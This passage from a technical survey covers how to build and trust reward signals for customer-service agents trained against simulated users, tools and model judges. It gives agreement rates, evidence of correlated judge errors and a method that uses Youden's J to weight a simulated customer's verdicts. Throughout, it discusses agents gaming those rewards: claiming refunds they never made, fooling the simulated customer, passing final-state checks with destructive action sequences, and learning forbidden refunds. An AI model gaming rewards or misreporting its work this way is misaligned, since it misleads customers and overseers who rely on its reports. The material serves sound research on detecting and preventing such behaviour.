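Chuang and colleagues report over 90% agreement between their judges and people, a figure that applies to detecting invented information. In a sample of 50 conversations, two experts and the judge agreed on 94.7% of those labels. They agreed on 82.7% of the labels for whether the agent completed the goal, which matters most for a reward. The paper calls both figures three-way agreement, but neither matches a whole number of conversations out of 50. Both match a whole number out of 150 comparisons, so they may be averages over the three possible pairs of raters.

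The raters agreed on 94.7% of labels, but the remaining 5% or so is several times the reported rates of invented information (1.33% and 0.67%). The true rates could therefore be noticeably higher.

People also checked 50 of the tracker's intermediate states and judged 92% of them correct. When the team replaced the tracker with a weaker model, GPT-4o, the share of conversations in which the tools invented something rose from 1.33% to 3.61%. The tracker's errors spread because the simulated tools read the proxy state before they answer. The team doesn't report how much the weaker tracker changed the judge's decisions.

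Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, give a harsher picture of how well models predict the effect of a tool call. They gave each model the tool's code and the exact starting records. When nothing should change, seven models got the records right 97–100% of the time. These are the results for one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, when the call did change something:

| Number of changes | Tool's reply correct | Records correct |
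|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3–6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7–12 | 26% | 4% |

A refund would often look normal to the agent even though the simulated records were wrong. The test required an exact match for every field, which is stricter than PayPal's judge, and the models answered without extended reasoning. The results still suggest limiting the scenario's expected state to the few facts that matter.

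A developer may also be able to do without a tracker. PayPal's tools accept requests in plain language, so something has to interpret them. If the refund tool instead takes an order number, an amount and a destination, a short program can update the records, even when a language model writes the tool's replies.

### Can one model supply independent signals?

In PayPal's default setup, one model, which the paper calls GPT-5o, plays the customer and the tools, tracks the state and judges the result. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) has one model do all this and write the tasks too. *CM2* (2026) also simulates the tools and rewards the agent according to a checklist.

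The proxy state still adds information to the customer's verdict because the tracker reads the tool calls. If the agent writes "your refund is done" without calling a tool, the gift card should stay at $10 in the proxy state, however happy the customer is. But the roles can share a misunderstanding. If the model misreads the rule about gift cards, the simulated tool may accept a forbidden refund, the tracker will record it and the judge may approve it.

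Studies of panels of language-model judges show how much errors can overlap:

- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided as much evidence as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.
- In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5. Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training made more similar errors than the average pair of different models.
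- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges pass a wrong answer when they would have made the same mistake, which favours models from the judge's own family.

A product reward is weaker when the customer and the judge make the same mistakes. Suppose each approves 10% of wrong episodes. Both would approve only 1% if their errors were independent, but about 4.5% if their errors were as correlated as those of the average pair in the nine-judge panel (0.39). The customer and the judge see different evidence, so their errors may overlap less, but nobody has measured the overlap for service agents.

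Chuang and colleagues tested the problem by changing which models played which roles. These are the goal completion rates for four of the five agents they tested:

| Agent | GPT-5o in all roles | GPT-5 as customer, tools and tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro in all roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 65.8% | 70.6% |
| 30-billion-parameter model before training | 65.6% | 53.8% | 64.6% |
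| The same model after imitating GPT-5 | 77.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% |

The agents finish in the same order every time, and the paper concludes that the results don't depend on one model family judging its own simulation. The stable order is good evidence of this for rankings, but a reward also depends on which individual episodes pass. Every agent scored lowest when the judge came from a different family than the simulators. GPT-5 may have simulated harder conversations, or a model may be more lenient towards conversations it simulated itself. The test can't distinguish these explanations, but having both judges score the same saved conversations would.

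### Letting models build the check

Models can also write a real test system and a program that checks it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CUA-GYM* for agents that operate computers through the screen. They generated 94 imitation web applications and a large set of tasks with checks. Each application has an interface that lets a program set, read and reset its records.

Two coding agents prepare each task. The Generator writes one program that creates the starting state and another that creates the correct final state. The Discriminator writes the program that scores the result. It can read both states but not the Generator's programs, because an agent that did both jobs would tend to check whether the construction steps were followed instead of whether the task was done.

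The pair has up to five rounds to meet five conditions:

- The program for the starting state runs without errors.
- So does the program for the correct final state.
- The check gives the correct final state a score of 1.
- It gives the untouched starting state a score of 0.
- It contains no forbidden shortcuts, such as giving points because a file exists.

A panel of models then rejected about 3,100 tasks. A strong agent attempted each remaining task, and a second judge scored its runs from the final screenshot. If the average scores from the program and the judge differed too much, the check went back to the Discriminator. This stage removed another 1,278 tasks and left 32,112. But comparing averages can miss errors that cancel out. If the program passes only the first of two runs and the judge passes only the second, the averages match.

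The fourth condition would have exposed the airline tasks that a silent agent passes. It also rules out refusal tasks, where the agent should leave the state unchanged. The solution, which Wang and colleagues didn't try, is to count the conversation and the tool log as part of the state. An empty conversation would then score 0, and one with a look-up and a proper explanation would score 1.

After a warm-up on successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, training on these tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a separate test of computer use. The researchers warn that their checks examine only the final state, so they can't tell a clean edit from a destructive sequence of actions with the same result. A service agent that refunded the wrong customer and then reversed the refund would also pass.

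### When the customer's judgment decides

If a customer wants help choosing a gift, the most direct evidence of success is whether the customer likes the suggestion. A developer can ask the simulated customer for a rating or have another model read the conversation and judge it.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* compares the two as rewards. Its researchers trained simulated users on about 130,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The people hadn't rated the replies, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred a rating from 1 to 5 for each turn from what the person wrote next. The researchers then used GRPO to train a small general assistant in conversations of up to three turns. Its reward was the average rating, either from the simulated user or from an outside judge, Qwen2.5-14B:

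| Simulated user | Source of the rating | Requirements met in a separate test | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 28.78% | None |
| Ordinary model told to act as a user | Outside judge | 39.79% | 5.26 |
| Ordinary model told to act as a user | Simulated user | 40.52% | 2.10 |
| Model trained on real conversations | Outside judge | 41.08% | 5.48 |
| Model trained on real conversations | Simulated user | 41.44% | 2.45 |

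The simulated user's rating worked as well as the outside judge's and took less than half the computation. It scored 0.7 points higher with the ordinary simulated user and 0.4 points higher with the trained one, but these differences are about the size of the variation between test runs (standard deviations of 0.2 to 1 point). A weak outside judge with three billion parameters did worse, scoring 34.82% with the better simulated user.

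The trained simulators' ratings matched people's only moderately, with a correlation of 0.38–0.40 on 909 conversations, where 1 would be perfect. The simulators also complained too rarely. In a test on real conversations, the four-billion-parameter simulator complained in only 55% of the turns where the real user had, so a reward based on its reactions would probably be too lenient.

These assistants had no tools and no database, so the study doesn't show whether the ratings would discourage a false refund claim. The researchers told Gemini to infer only judgments that a user could realistically make, such as whether a reply covered every part of the request.

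Few customer-service tasks depend entirely on taste. When a customer wants help choosing a gift, a program can still check that the agent quoted the right price and didn't order the gift without the customer's clear approval. If failing either check gives zero reward, the simulated customer's rating only has to rank the conversations that pass both.

### Measuring how far to trust the verdict

A developer can estimate how much weight to give the simulated user's verdict on tasks without a database check by comparing the verdict with the check on tasks that have one. This procedure is an inference from research on other kinds of training, and no study cited here has tried it with service agents.

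The measure to use is J, known as Youden's index:

J = share of correct episodes that the customer approves − share of wrong episodes that the customer approves

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that when GRPO standardizes the rewards, a correct episode scores J/σ higher on average than a wrong one, where σ is the rewards' standard deviation. If J is positive, errors in the reward slow learning but don't change its direction. If J is zero, the model learns nothing useful, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. They confirmed this by adding errors to the rewards of a model learning to write Python. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the same J/σ scaling and explains that subtracting the group average cancels out a constant rate of false approvals.

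Random errors in the verdicts lower performance surprisingly little while J is positive. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the peak score on programming tests was 0.892 when 5% of verdicts were wrong in each direction, 0.851 when 40% were, and 0.781 when 50% were, which makes J zero. These runs used a single random seed.

The results described earlier are enough to calculate J for several signals:

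| Signal | Compared with | Approves correct episodes | Approves wrong episodes | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People playing the customer, in the study by Zhou and colleagues | State check | 67% | 71% | −0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as transcript judge, in Im's study | State check | 98.5% | 92.3% | 0.06 |
| Write check, in Im's study | Reviewers with the policy | 97% | 51% | 0.46 |
| State check, in Im's study | Reviewers with the policy | 81% | 17% | 0.64 |

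An agent would learn almost nothing about getting the records right from the first two signals. Counting explained refusals as approvals would raise the first J to about 0.08, based on the earlier estimate of their number.

The procedure for a new simulated customer has five steps:

1. Choose tasks that have a reliable state check and resemble the unchecked ones.
2. Make a copy of the agent and train it briefly on these tasks with the verdict as the only reward. Keep running the state check, but hide its result from the training.
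3. Calculate J from the verdicts and the hidden results, separately for each kind of task.
4. On unchecked tasks, multiply each episode's score by J, after dividing by the standard deviation so that the division doesn't cancel the weight. If J is zero or negative, leave those tasks out.
5. Discard the copy, and repeat the measurement as the real agent improves.

The second step matters because the customer's verdicts will look more reliable than they are if the agent being judged has already been trained by the state check not to lie. The copy has the same incentive to fool the customer as an agent on unchecked tasks does.

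Estimating J reliably takes a reasonable number of episodes. If the customer approves 90% of correct episodes and 40% of wrong ones, J is the difference, 0.50. The margin of error is about ±0.08 with 200 correct and 200 wrong episodes, and about ±0.25 with 20 of each. It is safer to use the lower end of that range as the value of J.

An average over all tasks can hide a harmful group. In this invented example, half the episodes of each kind are correct:

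| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Approves correct episodes | Approves wrong episodes | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the shop allows | 80% | 90% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Returns the shop must refuse | 20% | 20% | 80% | −0.60 |
| All tasks | 100% | 76% | 48% | 0.28 |

A developer who used the overall figure would train the agent to make forbidden refunds. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a similar problem in programming tasks. A faulty set of tests looked harmless on average, but close to half of the reward it wrongly gave went to code with real bugs, mostly on a predictable group of tasks.

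J can also change during training, as Rad and colleagues point out. Suppose 40% of the wrong episodes are false claims, which the customer approves 95% of the time, and the rest are mistaken refusals, approved 5% of the time. The customer then approves 41% of wrong episodes and 90% of correct ones, so J is 0.49. Training would soon reduce the mistaken refusals, because the customer rarely approves them. The false claims would remain, and the customer approves those slightly more often than real refunds, so J would fall towards −0.05. Measuring J separately for false claims would show this problem from the start.

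The state check also makes mistakes, so a person should read some of the episodes where it disagrees with the customer before relying on J. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) automates part of this for maths problems. A language model rechecks answers that a simple checker rejected, and training corrects for the estimated rate of wrongful rejections.

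Tasks that depend on the customer's taste have no database check to hide. Instead, people have to rate a sample of the conversations so the developer can compare their ratings with the simulated customer's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends repeating this kind of comparison for every pairing of model and judge, so changing either the agent or the simulated customer would require new ratings.
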